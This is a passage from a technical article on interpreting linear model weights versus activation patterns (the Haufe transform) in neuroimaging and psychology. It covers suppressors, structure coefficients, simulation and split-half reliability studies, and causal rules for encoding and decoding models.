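If the factors are uncorrelated, Σ_ŝ is diagonal and the rule for one output gives each column of A. ICA and many other methods produce uncorrelated factors by default. If the factors are correlated, the pattern of each depends on which others are in the model. Suppose we extract two factors in the heartbeat example, ŝ₁ = x₁ − x₂ = s and ŝ₂ = x₁ = s + d. The theorem then assigns ŝ₁ the pattern (0, −1), although s is present only in the first channel. This is correct because, when s + d is held fixed, a rise in s requires an equal fall in d, which x₂ records. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe this difficulty for encoding models with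 several correlated predictors. Applied to s alone, the rule for one output still gives (1, 0).

When there are as many factors as inputs, W is square and has an inverse. Then Wᵀx = ŝ can be solved for x, so A is the inverse of Wᵀ and ε is zero. In the heartbeat example, the filters (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover s and d. Inverting Wᵀ gives the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1), so s reaches only the first channel and d reaches both.

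With fewer factors than inputs, Wᵀ has no inverse. Haufe and colleagues warn that the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, the standard substitute for matrices that aren't square, doesn't give the patterns. For a single filter w, the pseudoinverse of wᵀ is w divided by its squared length, so the filter (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5), which is just the filter rescaled. This vector satisfies wᵀa = 1, but so do infinitely many others. The pattern is the one that also leaves the noise uncorrelated with the output, and finding it requires Σₓ, which the pseudoinverse does not use.

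We can also convert a known pattern into a filter by solving the rule for w, which gives w ∝ Σₓ⁻¹a. For the pattern (1, 0) in the Gaussian example, this returns the filter (1, 2). Haufe and colleagues see two uses for this. The pattern may come from a computational model of how a source reaches the sensors, in which case the filter is called a beamformer. Or it may come from an earlier recording with the same signal but different noise. Combining that pattern with the new recording's covariance matrix can then give a better filter than the one from the earlier recording.

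### When the weights already match the pattern

According to Haufe and colleagues, we can read filter weights directly as a pattern only if the inputs are uncorrelated. This condition needs a small correction, because the inputs must also have equal variances. If Σₓ has zeros off the diagonal, the rule becomes

a_j ∝ σ_j² w_j

where σ_j² is the variance of input j. Take two uncorrelated inputs with variances 4 and 1 and weights 1 and 2. The pattern is proportional to (4, 2), so the input with the smaller weight has the larger pattern entry. The variance also converts the units of a weight into those of a pattern entry.

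Every filter is proportional to its pattern only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. To see this, suppose Σₓw is a multiple of w for every w. Choosing a w with a single nonzero entry shows that the corresponding input is uncorrelated with all the others. Choosing a w with two entries of 1 and zeros elsewhere then shows that those two inputs have the same variance.

A particular filter can match its pattern under a weaker condition, which is that the filter is an eigenvector of Σₓ, a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. For example, the two neighbouring electrodes that share a signal have equally strong noise, so they have the same variance v. If their covariance is c, multiplying the filter (1, 1) by Σₓ gives (v + c, v + c), so the filter is proportional to its pattern even though the electrodes are correlated. An analyst can't tell from the weights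 alone that this has happened, and checking means computing Σₓw, which already gives the pattern.

### Least squares and linear discriminants

For models that we fit by least squares, the pattern turns out to be something much simpler. The weights are w = Σₓ⁻¹Cov[x, y], and so

Σₓw = ΣₓΣₓ⁻¹Cov[x, y] = Cov[x, y]

For least-squares weights, the covariance matrix and its inverse cancel, so the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each input with the target, which anyone can compute one input at a time without fitting a model. This follows from the condition that defines the least-squares solution: the error y − ŝ has zero covariance with every input, so each input has the same covariance with ŝ as with y.

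The same holds for linear discriminant analysis, with the mean difference in place of the covariance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the exact factor. Let π be the share of examples in the positive class and Σ the covariance matrix within a class. The matrix for all examples together is then

Σₓ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

and multiplying it by the filter w = Σ⁻¹Δμ gives

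Σₓw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The expression in the brackets is a single number, so the pattern is proportional to Δμ. In the Gaussian example, that number is about 6.4, and the product is about (19.1, 0), a multiple of the mean difference (3, 0).

For this filter, the covariance within a class would have given the same direction, because ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ is Δμ. For other filters the choice of covariance matters, and the theorem requires the covariance over all examples. For the output x₁ + x₂ in the Gaussian example, that covariance gives a pattern proportional to (1, −0.05), while the covariance within a class gives one proportional to (1, −0.21).

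### What the multivariate model adds

Converting the weights of a linear discriminant trained on 64 electrodes gives a map of the difference between the two class averages at each electrode, the same map that subtracting the averages would give. Haufe and colleagues state that least squares and linear discriminants improve the estimate of the target, but for interpretation add nothing to what an analysis of one input at a time can show. The classifier does provide an estimate for each example and a measure of how accurate these estimates are on new data.

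The equivalence is exact only for least squares and methods that reduce to it. A penalty on the weights breaks it, and so does a loss other than the squared error, such as the one in logistic regression, a classifier that models the probability of each class. The errors of such a model can covary with the inputs, and the pattern differs from Cov[x, y] by exactly that amount:

Cov[x, ŝ] = Cov[x, y] − Cov[x, y − ŝ]

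In the Gaussian example, the ridge penalty from the previous section made the two weights equal at λ = 0.15, so the output is proportional to x₁ + x₂. Its pattern is again proportional to (1, −0.05), with a nonzero entry for x₂, which carries no signal. As the penalty grows without limit, the direction of the weights approaches (1, 0) and that of the pattern approaches (1, −0.09). A heavy penalty therefore moves the weights towards the mean difference, but converting them to a pattern moves the result away from it again. Haufe and colleagues describe the result in this limit as the mean difference "smoothed" by the covariance of the data.

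The entries look tiny only because x₂ varies on a small scale. The correlation of x₂ with the output is −0.23 at λ = 0.15 and approaches −0.43.

These patterns correctly describe the outputs. The penalised filter subtracts too little of the noise in x₁, so some of that noise stays in ŝ, and x₂ is correlated with it. A pattern shows where the model's output is present in the data, and the output is only an estimate of the target. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting a pattern without looking at the factor it belongs to. For a decoder, they suggest using its accuracy on new examples to judge whether the pattern is worth interpreting. If a classifier performs at chance, its output still has a pattern, but there is no reason to connect that pattern with the task.

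When the target is known, an analyst can find which inputs vary with it by computing Cov[x, y], without using the model. Cov[x, ŝ] shows which inputs the model's output varies with. The difference between the two covariances shows which inputs vary with the model's errors. But this comparison needs data that the model was not fitted on, because a model with more inputs than examples can often reproduce its training labels perfectly. When it does, ŝ equals y on those examples, and the two covariances are identical whatever the weights are.

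The conversion is most useful when there is no known target. For example, a recording of someone resting with closed eyes has no labels marking when a particular brain rhythm is strong. ICA and related methods use only the statistics of the data to find filters that isolate such rhythms, so there is no y to compare the inputs with. Haufe and colleagues point out that finding the filters first and then converting them is computationally easier than estimating the patterns and factors together.

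### Patterns as a regression of the data on the output

We can also find the pattern by predicting the inputs from the output. Haufe and colleagues credit this approach to the 2005 recipes for EEG analysis by Parra and colleagues. It chooses the A that minimises the squared difference between x and Aŝ, summed over all inputs and examples. The solution is again ΣₓWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, because the error of a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with the predictors, which here are the factors. For one output, each entry a_j is the slope of the least-squares line through a plot of input j against the output.

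This form makes it easy to add assumptions about the signal. A researcher who believes that only a few brain regions carry the signal can put an L1 penalty on the entries of A instead of on the weights, which turns the regression into a lasso. Haufe and colleagues also mention penalties that favour spatially smooth patterns, and expect such assumptions to help most when data are few or very noisy.

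With a single output and an L1 penalty, we minimise half the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the pattern's entries. Each entry of the solution is the covariance Cov[x_j, ŝ] moved towards zero by λ, stopping at zero, and then divided by Var[ŝ] as before. For the output x₁ + x₂ in the Gaussian example, a penalty of 0.2 changes the covariances from 2.97 and −0.15 to 2.77 and 0. The second entry was nonzero only because of leftover noise, but the penalty would also have removed a real signal of that size.

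### Covariance or correlation

Each pattern entry has the units of its input, so we can't compare an entry for blood pressure with one for age. We can compare the inputs' correlations with the output instead. Any input that is uncorrelated with the output, including a suppressor, gets zero on both measures, but the choice of measure affects how the other inputs compare.

Suppose the signal s has variance 1 and reaches two channels equally strongly, but the noise has variance 9 in the first channel and 1 in the second. Both channels have a covariance of 1 with s, but their correlations with s are 0.32 and 0.71. Covariance is the right measure for finding where a source projects, because a map of correlations would make the signal seem weaker wherever there is more noise. Haufe and colleagues prefer covariance for this reason.

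Haufe and colleagues also describe a situation in which correlation is preferable to covariance. EEG recordings can contain a weak brain signal that follows the task closely, together with much larger artefacts, such as muscle activity, that happen to correlate slightly with the task. If the brain signal has a standard deviation of 1 microvolt and a correlation of 0.8 with a target of variance 1, its covariance with the target is 0.8. An artefact with a standard deviation of 50 microvolts and a correlation of 0.05 has a covariance of 2.5, so the covariance map would peak at the artefact. Haufe and colleagues consider such a map technically correct, since the artefact does vary with the task in these data, but they accept that an analyst may want to highlight only the channels that are closely related to the task.

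### Structure coefficients in psychology

Psychologists had a name for the correlation version long before 2013. A structure coefficient is the correlation between a predictor and the predicted outcome. In our notation it is

Corr(x_j, ŝ) = a_j · Std(ŝ) / Std(x_j)

so it is a pattern entry in standardised units. Nimon, Zientek and Thompson (2015), in *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients*, quote an argument for it that Bruce Thompson and Gloria Borrello made in 1985. Researchers who used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly with each other, already had good reasons to interpret structure coefficients instead of weights. Regression is a special case of that analysis, so the same reasons should apply to it.

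For least squares, the structure coefficient equals r/R, where r is the predictor's correlation with the actual outcome and R is the correlation between the predicted and the actual outcome. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, take this shortcut from a 2001 paper by Troy Courville and Thompson. It is the standardised form of the earlier result about least-squares patterns.

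The two predictors from Statistical Horizons had correlations of 0.40 and 0.20 with the outcome and standardised weights of 0.44 and −0.06. R is about 0.40, so the structure coefficients are about 0.99 and 0.50. Someone looking only at the weights would dismiss the second predictor or take its relation to the outcome to be slightly negative, but it shares a quarter of its variance with the predictions (0.50 squared). In Walker's salary data for private institutions, where education was a suppressor, R is 0.6 and the structure coefficient of education is only 0.014 / 0.6, or about 0.02.

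Courville and Thompson recommended reporting structure coefficients, or plain correlations with the outcome, alongside standardised weights whenever predictors are correlated. According to Nimon and colleagues, a small weight with a large structure coefficient means that the predictor shares its information with others that received the weight instead, while a large weight with a small structure coefficient indicates suppression. Nathans and colleagues add that structure coefficients can't show which predictors share information with each other, or which predictor a suppressor corrects.

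A structure coefficient is easy to overrate because it is divided by R. If a model explains 1% of the variance in the outcome, then R is 0.1, and a predictor with a correlation of 0.09 with the outcome has a structure coefficient of 0.9. The predictor accounts for most of the variance in the model's predictions, but those predictions explain very little of the outcome. For the same reason, a decoder's accuracy should be checked before its pattern is interpreted. Because all predictors in a model share the same R, their structure coefficients have the same ranking as their correlations with the outcome.

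Small samples add a modest error. Nimon and colleagues simulated 675,000 samples of 20 to 200 observations and found that squared structure coefficients were on average 0.03 too low. Small samples inflate both r² and R², but they inflate R², the denominator, more. A standard correction for this inflation reduced the average error to 0.01.

### Computing a pattern in practice

Neuroimagers now often refer to the conversion as the Haufe transform. Written as Σₓw, it seems to require the full covariance matrix, which can be enormous. An fMRI scan, which measures blood oxygen throughout the brain, may have 100,000 voxels (small cubes of tissue), and their covariance matrix has ten billion entries, or 80 gigabytes at the usual precision. But the equivalent form Cov[x, ŝ] needs only one number per input:

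1. Apply the model to every example and record its output. For a classifier, take the weighted sum wᵀx + b and not the label or the probability.
2. Subtract the mean from the output and from each input.
3. For each input, multiply its values by the outputs and average the products over the examples.
4. Divide every result by the variance of the output.

If the rows of a matrix X hold the centred inputs of each example and the column ŝ holds the centred outputs, these steps amount to

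a = Xᵀŝ / (ŝᵀŝ)

With several correlated outputs, the last step multiplies by Σ_ŝ⁻¹, which is only a K × K matrix, instead of dividing. The *haufe transforms* documentation page from PennLINC, a neuroimaging lab, gives the same procedure for one output but normalises by the actual target instead of the model's output. This changes the pattern's length but not its direction.

Many analysts standardise the inputs before they fit a model. The pattern then describes the standardised inputs, and its entries are proportional to correlations. Multiplying each pattern entry by the standard deviation of its input returns the pattern to the original units. Each weight has to be divided by that standard deviation instead.

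## What simulations and brain recordings show

Converting a filter to its pattern is exact when the covariances are exact. In practice, analysts estimate the covariances from a limited sample, and the data may not fit the forward model. In a simulation, researchers can measure how accurate the resulting map is because they know which channels contain the signal. They don't know this for real recordings, so they rely on indirect checks, such as whether the map is physically plausible or recurs in other people.

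### A simulation with a known map

Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 samples from 64 channels arranged in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal made up 10% of the data and followed the class label, with some random variation. It appeared as two blobs of opposite sign, in the upper left and lower left corners of the grid. A distractor made up 60% and appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, so it overlapped with the signal in one corner. The remaining 30% was Gaussian noise whose covariance matrix they drew at random for each dataset.

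They trained logistic regression on each dataset without a penalty, with an L1 penalty and with an L2 penalty. They then compared the filters, and the patterns derived from them, with the map they had used to insert the signal.

| Estimated map | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Filter, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Filter, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Filter, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
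| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Pattern from any of the filters | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, which contained the distractor but no signal. These weights hardly changed from one dataset to the next, so they would have passed a significance test. The penalties brought the filters closer to the true map, as the L2 penalty did in the Gaussian example, but even the L2 filter shared only 58% of its variance with that map. The filters looked very different from each other, yet they all led to nearly the same pattern.

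Channel-wise correlation did worse than covariance because of the upper left corner, where the distractor added so much variance that the correlation with the label dropped sharply. The signal was as strong there as in the lower left.

As with least squares and linear discriminants, the patterns were no better than the covariance of each channel with the label. Converting filters to patterns was more useful in a second set of simulations, which used ICA to find the signal without labels. The ICA filter again had large weights in the upper right corner, while its pattern closely resembled the true map.

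Haufe and colleagues generated the data from the same linear forward model that their theorem uses, with the signal independent of the distractor and the noise. Under these conditions the patterns have to approach the true map as the sample grows, so their agreement with it in the simulation is unsurprising. The simulation also shows that 1,000 samples are enough for 64 channels, and that the filters of ordinary classifiers can be far from the true map.

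Real brain processes are often correlated. If a person's heart beats faster during the task, the channels that record the heartbeat will vary with the task and appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues don't regard this as an error, since these channels carry information about the task. But they concede that data analysis can't establish whether two processes are correlated because the brain works that way or because the experiment presented two stimuli together.

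### Electrical sources and blood flow

The physics of EEG provides a partial check on whether a vector is an activation pattern. Currents in the brain spread through the head before they reach the scalp, so an active patch of cortex produces a smooth map of voltages across the electrodes. The usual model of such a patch is a dipole, a tiny current between two neighbouring points. If a vector shows how one source reaches the electrodes, a single dipole somewhere in the brain should reproduce it.

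Haufe and colleagues tried this on a five-minute recording from 59 electrodes. The participant sat in a parked car with closed eyes, which strengthens the alpha rhythm, an oscillation at 8 to 13 cycles per second. They extracted the five components with the clearest alpha rhythm and fitted a dipole to each pattern and each filter.

The dipoles reproduced the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filters with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. The dipoles fitted to the patterns lay in the motor and visual areas, where earlier research had located such rhythms. The filters had their largest weights over the centre of the head, even for components that came from the back. The dipoles fitted to the filters lay at the surface of the brain, and would have ended up in the skull or skin if the search had extended that far.

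Haufe and colleagues fitted dipoles to filters as a demonstration, knowing that this is wrong in principle. A filter combines electrodes to cancel other sources, so it need not look like a voltage map. The good fits to the patterns are more interesting, because the method that found the components used only their frequencies and no information about the physics of the head. Still, the analysis covered only five components from one person, and a good fit shows only that a single source could have produced the map.

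The third test used simultaneous fMRI and electrode recordings from the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque. Both the filters and the patterns showed that the fMRI signal followed electrical activity by about five seconds and was most closely related to high frequencies. The patterns were smoother and also showed the dip after about 15 seconds that is typical of blood flow. This is weaker evidence than the dipole fits because the maps could be judged only against what physiologists expected to see.

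### A strong signal can make the weights look right

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that Haufe and colleagues had chosen cases with a weak signal. They wanted to find out how often weights mislead when the noise is real and the signal is stronger. They used a five-minute recording from electrodes inside the skull of a patient with epilepsy, who was resting with closed eyes. They kept 38 good channels, cut the recording into one-second trials, and randomly assigned the trials to two imaginary conditions, A and B. Then they added an artificial response to some of the channels in condition A.

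The added response ranged in size from 1 to 8 times the standard deviation of the average trace in condition B, and it appeared in as few as 2 channels or as many as all 38. For each combination of size and number of channels, they trained a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, and a sparse method that groups the measurements by channel and selects among the groups. They ranked the channels by their contribution to each classifier and counted a false positive whenever a channel without an added response ranked too high.

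False positives occurred only when the signal was weak. In most cases a channel without signal was unlikely to reach the top ten, and the sparse method made fewer such errors than the SVM. The cosine similarity between the SVM's channel contributions and the true signal averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives, mostly when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights "can, in some cases, be trusted", but admit that it isn't easy to tell whether a given dataset is one of those cases.

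The choice of classifier probably explains much of the disagreement. With LDA, a stronger signal wouldn't bring the weights closer to the activation pattern. Doubling the mean difference doubles every weight, so a suppressor's weight stays just as large relative to the others. But when an SVM can separate the classes completely, its weights point along the shortest line between the two clouds of examples, and as the clouds move apart, this line turns towards the mean difference, which is the activation pattern. So an SVM's weights show the activation pattern well when the signal is much stronger than the noise, in which case there is little need to cancel the noise.

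Two features of the design also make the result less reassuring. First, suppression depends on how the noise is correlated between channels, and all the simulations used one patient's noise. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda list this among the things they did not vary. Second, if only two channels have any signal, a top-ten list must include at least eight without it. False positives were therefore least likely when the signal was strong and widespread, but they report that typically only 2 to 20% of channels respond to a given condition in real recordings of this kind. They did not convert the weights to patterns, so the study can't show whether weights or patterns give the better map.

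### Do maps replicate in other people?

When the truth is unknown, researchers can at least train the same model on two separate groups of people and compare the maps. Several have done this for functional connectivity, the correlation between the activity of two brain regions over time. A scan of a resting person gives one correlation for every pair of regions, and a linear model can use them all to predict, for example, an intelligence test score.

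Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, repeatedly drew 400 unrelated young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans, and split them into halves of 200. Each person had 70,500 connections between 376 brain regions. They trained models on each half to predict fluid intelligence, vocabulary and overall cognition. They then compared the weights from the two halves using the intraclass correlation, which here equals the ordinary correlation, with 0 meaning no agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

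The predictions were modestly accurate, correlating at up to about 0.3 with the actual scores, but the weights were close to unrepeatable. Their reliability was 0.11 to 0.15 for ridge regression and 0.01 to 0.04 for the lasso. Converting the weights to patterns raised reliability to 0.18 to 0.36 for ridge and 0.20 to 0.33 for the lasso, which was still too low to locate intelligence in the brain. In one typical pair of halves, the pattern for fluid intelligence highlighted the temporal cortex in one half and the prefrontal cortex and striatum in the other. The connectivity data don't fully explain the low reliability, because models that predicted a person's sex from the same connections had much more reliable weights (0.34 for ridge).

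Earlier studies had reported far more stable weights. Tian and Zalesky traced this to comparing models from different rounds of cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their people. Compared this way, the ridge weights had a reliability above 0.98.

In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a much larger sample of 5,260 children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study. They split the sample into halves of about 2,630 in 126 different ways and predicted 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health. The table shows the reliability for cognition in both studies. Kernel ridge regression predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar connectivity, and the version Chen and colleagues used is equivalent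 to a linear model.

| Sample | Model | Weights | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 adults per half | Lasso | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 200 adults per half | Ridge | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 200 adults per half | Kernel ridge | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| About 2,630 children per half | Lasso | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| About 2,630 children per half | Ridge | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| About 2,630 children per half | Kernel ridge | 0.16 | 0.75 |

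The raw weights were still unreliable with thousands of children. Patterns from a sample of 200 were more reliable than weights from the full sample. For personality and mental health, the reliability of the patterns from kernel ridge regression reached 0.57 and 0.53, compared with 0.09 and 0.08 for the weights.

The two studies differ on how reliable univariate statistics are, which relate each connection to the score separately. Tian and Zalesky found these statistics more reliable than anything else they tried, though their reliability for cognition was still below 0.4. In the ABCD data, the statistics had a reliability of 0.58 for cognition, which was lower than that of the patterns but far higher than that of the weights.

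The two studies also found different relationships between accuracy and reliability, which can both be true because the studies varied different things. Tian and Zalesky changed the inputs for the same target. Dividing the brain into 15 networks instead of 300 raised the reliability of the weights from below 0.1 to above 0.3, but made the predictions 9 to 45% less accurate. Chen and colleagues used the same inputs to predict different measures, and found that the measures their models predicted best also had the most reliable maps, with a correlation of 0.78 between accuracy and reliability for the patterns.

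### Why a reliable map can still be wrong

The weights are unstable because they are fitted to tens of thousands of nearly collinear connections in at most a few thousand people. Suppression is a separate problem that would remain even if the weights replicated perfectly. Split-half studies therefore show that weights are hard to reproduce, but they don't test whether weights or patterns locate a signal better.

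Patterns can also gain reliability for a reason that has little to do with the target. Multiplying by the covariance matrix emphasises the directions in which the inputs vary most, which are much the same in every sample. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 9 and 1, and the weights are (1, 1) in one sample and (1, −1) in another. The cosine similarity of the two weight vectors is zero, but the patterns are proportional to (9, 1) and (9, −1), and their similarity is 0.98. If the weights in the second sample had been (−1, 1), the similarity of the patterns would have been −0.98. This may be why the reliability of patterns varied so much in Tian and Zalesky's data. For ridge regression and overall cognition, the standard deviation of reliability across the 100 splits was 0.04 for weights and 0.19 for patterns.

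Chen and colleagues separate the two issues mathematically. Let f be the true map, f_S the map estimated from a sample S, and f̄ the average of f_S over all possible samples. Then the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E‖f_S − f‖² = ‖f̄ − f‖² + E‖f_S − f̄‖²

The last term is the variance of the map from sample to sample, which is small for a reliable map. The other term is the bias, the distance between the average map and the truth, and no number of replications reveals it. Reliability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct map.

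A penalty on the weights smooths the pattern with the covariance of the data. This can reduce variance, which probably helps to explain why the patterns in the ABCD study were more reliable than univariate statistics, but it also adds bias. In the Gaussian example, a heavy penalty gives x₂ a small false entry that would appear in every large sample.

A pattern may be reliable and unbiased even if the model it describes predicts poorly. In the ABCD data, the predictions of kernel ridge regression had an average correlation of only 0.16 with the cognitive scores, so they accounted for less than 3% of the variance. Yet the model's patterns had a reliability of 0.75.

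Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, had already split the quality of a brain map into reproducibility and representativeness. Representativeness is the map's closeness to the true solution, which they measure by the angle between the two vectors. Their theoretical definition of the true solution is the least-squares weights for data without noise in the target, but those weights are a filter. In the heartbeat example the weights would be (1, −1), so by this definition a map that shows the signal in both channels would be perfect.

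Kia and colleagues accept that the conversion to patterns is sound in theory but doubt its practical use, because small samples give poor estimates of the covariance matrix. Computing only the covariance of each input with the output avoids estimating the full matrix, but the results still have sampling error. An estimated correlation near zero is typically off by about 0.07 with 200 people and 0.02 with 2,630.

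### How neuroimagers use the conversion now

Studies that predict behaviour from connectivity now routinely apply the conversion after training a model and before drawing a brain map. In *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2022) explain the conversion with a version of the two-channel example in which the distractor is head motion, a common problem in brain scans.

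Chen, Tam and colleagues applied the conversion to scans of 1,858 children from the ABCD study, at rest and during three tasks. They also compared kernel regression with ordinary ridge regression. The weights from the two methods correlated at 0.66 and the patterns at 0.99, so the choice of method hardly affected the patterns. Cognition, personality and mental health had largely distinct patterns. Within cognition, the patterns for different tests had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.29 for the test scores themselves. They suggest that connectivity mostly reflects abilities that the tests have in common. Some of the similarity could also come from the conversion, since it pulls all the patterns towards the directions in which connectivity varies most.

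The same caution applies to the results of Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*. They trained kernel ridge regression to distinguish people who identified as African American from people who identified as white American in two datasets, of 822 and 472 people. They converted the weights and averaged them within each brain region, and the resulting maps from the two datasets correlated at 0.73. This is higher than most of the figures for single connections, partly because averaging removes noise. Both datasets also come from the Human Connectome Project, so a bias in how the project collects or processes its scans could appear in both maps.

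Han and colleagues compared the patterns for ethnicity with patterns from models that predicted lifestyle. The correlation was −0.70 for income and −0.61 for education, even though the ethnicity model had adjusted for both. They interpreted this as evidence of shared brain features. But the example with variances 9 and 1 shows that converted maps can be strongly alike or strongly opposed even when the weights have nothing in common. The size of these correlations is therefore hard to interpret without the weights.

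Researchers have also begun to use the term "Haufe transformation" more broadly. In *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition*, Buianova and Pat (2026) predicted general cognitive ability from 317 bodily measurements in more than 30,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. Their models were nonlinear combinations of decision trees, which have no weight vector to convert. They use the term for the correlation between each measurement and the model's prediction, which psychologists would call a structure coefficient. For a nonlinear model, this correlation captures only the linear part of the relation. They computed the correlations on people who were not in the training data, which avoids the problem of a model merely reproducing that data.

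The strongest negative correlation with the model's predictions was −0.44, for fat within the thigh muscles. The predictions correlated with cognition at only 0.40, so if the model's errors are unrelated to muscle fat, the correlation between muscle fat and cognition is about −0.44 × 0.40, or −0.18.

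## When weights or patterns support a causal conclusion

Weights and patterns describe associations. A weight relates an input to the target with the other inputs held fixed, and a pattern entry relates the input, taken alone, to the model's output. Either can equal a causal effect, meaning the change in the target when someone sets the input to a new value, but only under assumptions about what causes what. For example, we can't tell from a correlation of −0.18 between fat in the thigh muscles and cognitive ability whether losing the fat would improve anyone's cognition.

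### Suppressors, confounders and mediators as graphs

We can draw these assumptions as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. An association between two variables can arise along any path that connects them, whichever way its arrows point, unless the path is blocked. Holding x₁ fixed blocks a chain, x₂ → x₁ → y, or a fork, x₂ ← x₁ → y. A collider, x₂ → x₁ ← y, where two arrows meet, blocks the path unless we hold fixed x₁ or something it causes.

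The pattern entry of x₂ depends on the paths that are open when we fix nothing, while its weight depends on the paths that are open when we fix all the other inputs. The table applies this to four small graphs, for a least-squares model. In the last graph, h is an unmeasured cause.

| Graph | Weight on x₂ | Pattern entry of x₂ | Effect on y of changing x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor: y → x₁ ← x₂ | Not zero | Zero | None |
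| Measured confounder: x₂ ← x₁ → y | Zero | Not zero | None |
| Mediator: x₂ → x₁ → y | Zero | Not zero | Yes, through x₁ |
| Hidden confounder: x₂ ← h → y | Not zero | Not zero | None |

The rows for the measured confounder and the mediator have the same weights and patterns but different effects. For the confounder, let x₁ have variance 1, and let x₂ and y each equal x₁ plus independent noise of variance 1. Changing x₂ then doesn't change y. For the mediator, let x₂ have variance 2, let x₁ equal 0.5x₂ plus independent noise of variance 0.5, and let y equal x₁ plus independent noise of variance 1. Raising x₂ by one unit then raises y by 0.5. Both cases have the same covariances, so the weights are (1, 0) and the pattern is (1, 1) in each. If all three variables are jointly Gaussian, no amount of observational data on them can distinguish the two cases.

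In the row for the hidden confounder, the input has both a large weight and a large pattern entry but no effect, so requiring both is not enough to support a causal conclusion.

### Stimulus before activity, or activity before response

The timing of an experiment rules out some causal graphs. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions remain in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. They distinguish experiments in which a stimulus precedes the measured brain activity from experiments in which the activity precedes a response, such as moving the left or right hand.

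A feature of brain activity is relevant in encoding if, taken alone, it depends statistically on the stimulus or response. It is relevant in decoding if leaving it out makes the best possible decoder worse, meaning that it still depends on the stimulus or response when all the other features are known. If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, a feature is relevant in encoding exactly when its covariance with the stimulus or response is nonzero, and relevant in decoding exactly when its least-squares weight is nonzero.

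| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | Stimulus before activity | Activity before response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause, but not a direct one |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

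When a feature and a stimulus are associated, one of them causes the other or something else causes both. If the experimenter chooses the stimuli at random, nothing in the brain can have influenced the choice, so the feature must be an effect of the stimulus. When a feature is associated with a response, we know only that the response didn't cause the earlier brain activity. Nobody can assign responses at random, so a hidden common cause is always possible.

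Relevance in decoding alone supports no causal conclusion in either kind of experiment. In the graph S → x₁ ← x₂, where S is the stimulus, x₂ is relevant in decoding but is not an effect of S. In S → x₁ → x₂, x₂ is an effect of S but is irrelevant in decoding, because it adds no information about S once x₁ is known. Decoding is informative when combined with encoding. A feature that varies with the stimulus but adds nothing to the decoder can only be an indirect effect. A feature that helps the decoder without varying with the stimulus acts as a suppressor, and provides what Weichwald and colleagues call brain state context. They object to dismissing such features as confounds, because their presence is a clue to the causal structure.

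*The right tool for the right question* (Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup, 2017) gives a numerical example in which a stimulus acts on region V, and V passes the effect on to regions D, C and T. The true effects of the stimulus on V, D, C and T are 1, −2, 1 and 2. Regressing each region on the stimulus recovers all four exactly. A linear decoder with unlimited data has a weight of 0.5 on V and zero on the rest. Leaving out V changes the weight on C to −1/7, which would suggest that the stimulus inhibits C when it excites it.

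Weichwald and colleagues also applied their rules to a real EEG recording. Seventeen men saw either a blank scene, the instruction to rest, or a target, the instruction to plan a reaching movement. The features were the strengths of the alpha rhythm in six components of the recording. All six varied with the instruction, so all six were effects of it. Only two, from the sensorimotor and visual areas, were relevant in decoding. Weichwald and colleagues concluded that at least one of those two responded directly to the instruction and that the other four responded only indirectly. Even a direct response could pass through a brain region outside the six components, since the analysis covered only those six.

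The conclusion about the four components depends on taking a failure to find an effect as evidence that there is none. Weichwald and colleagues accepted a component as irrelevant if its p-value across participants exceeded 0.10, and one of the four had a p-value of 0.126. They acknowledge that more data or a more sensitive test could change the result.

The rules also assume faithfulness, which means that variables connected by a causal path are not independent by coincidence. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent, that each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the response is their product. Neither is associated with the response by itself, so under the rules we would wrongly conclude that neither is a cause. Weichwald and colleagues consider such coincidences unlikely unless something in nature makes them more likely, as regulation may. For example, a good thermostat keeps a room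 at a constant temperature, so the heating and the temperature are uncorrelated even though one causes the other.

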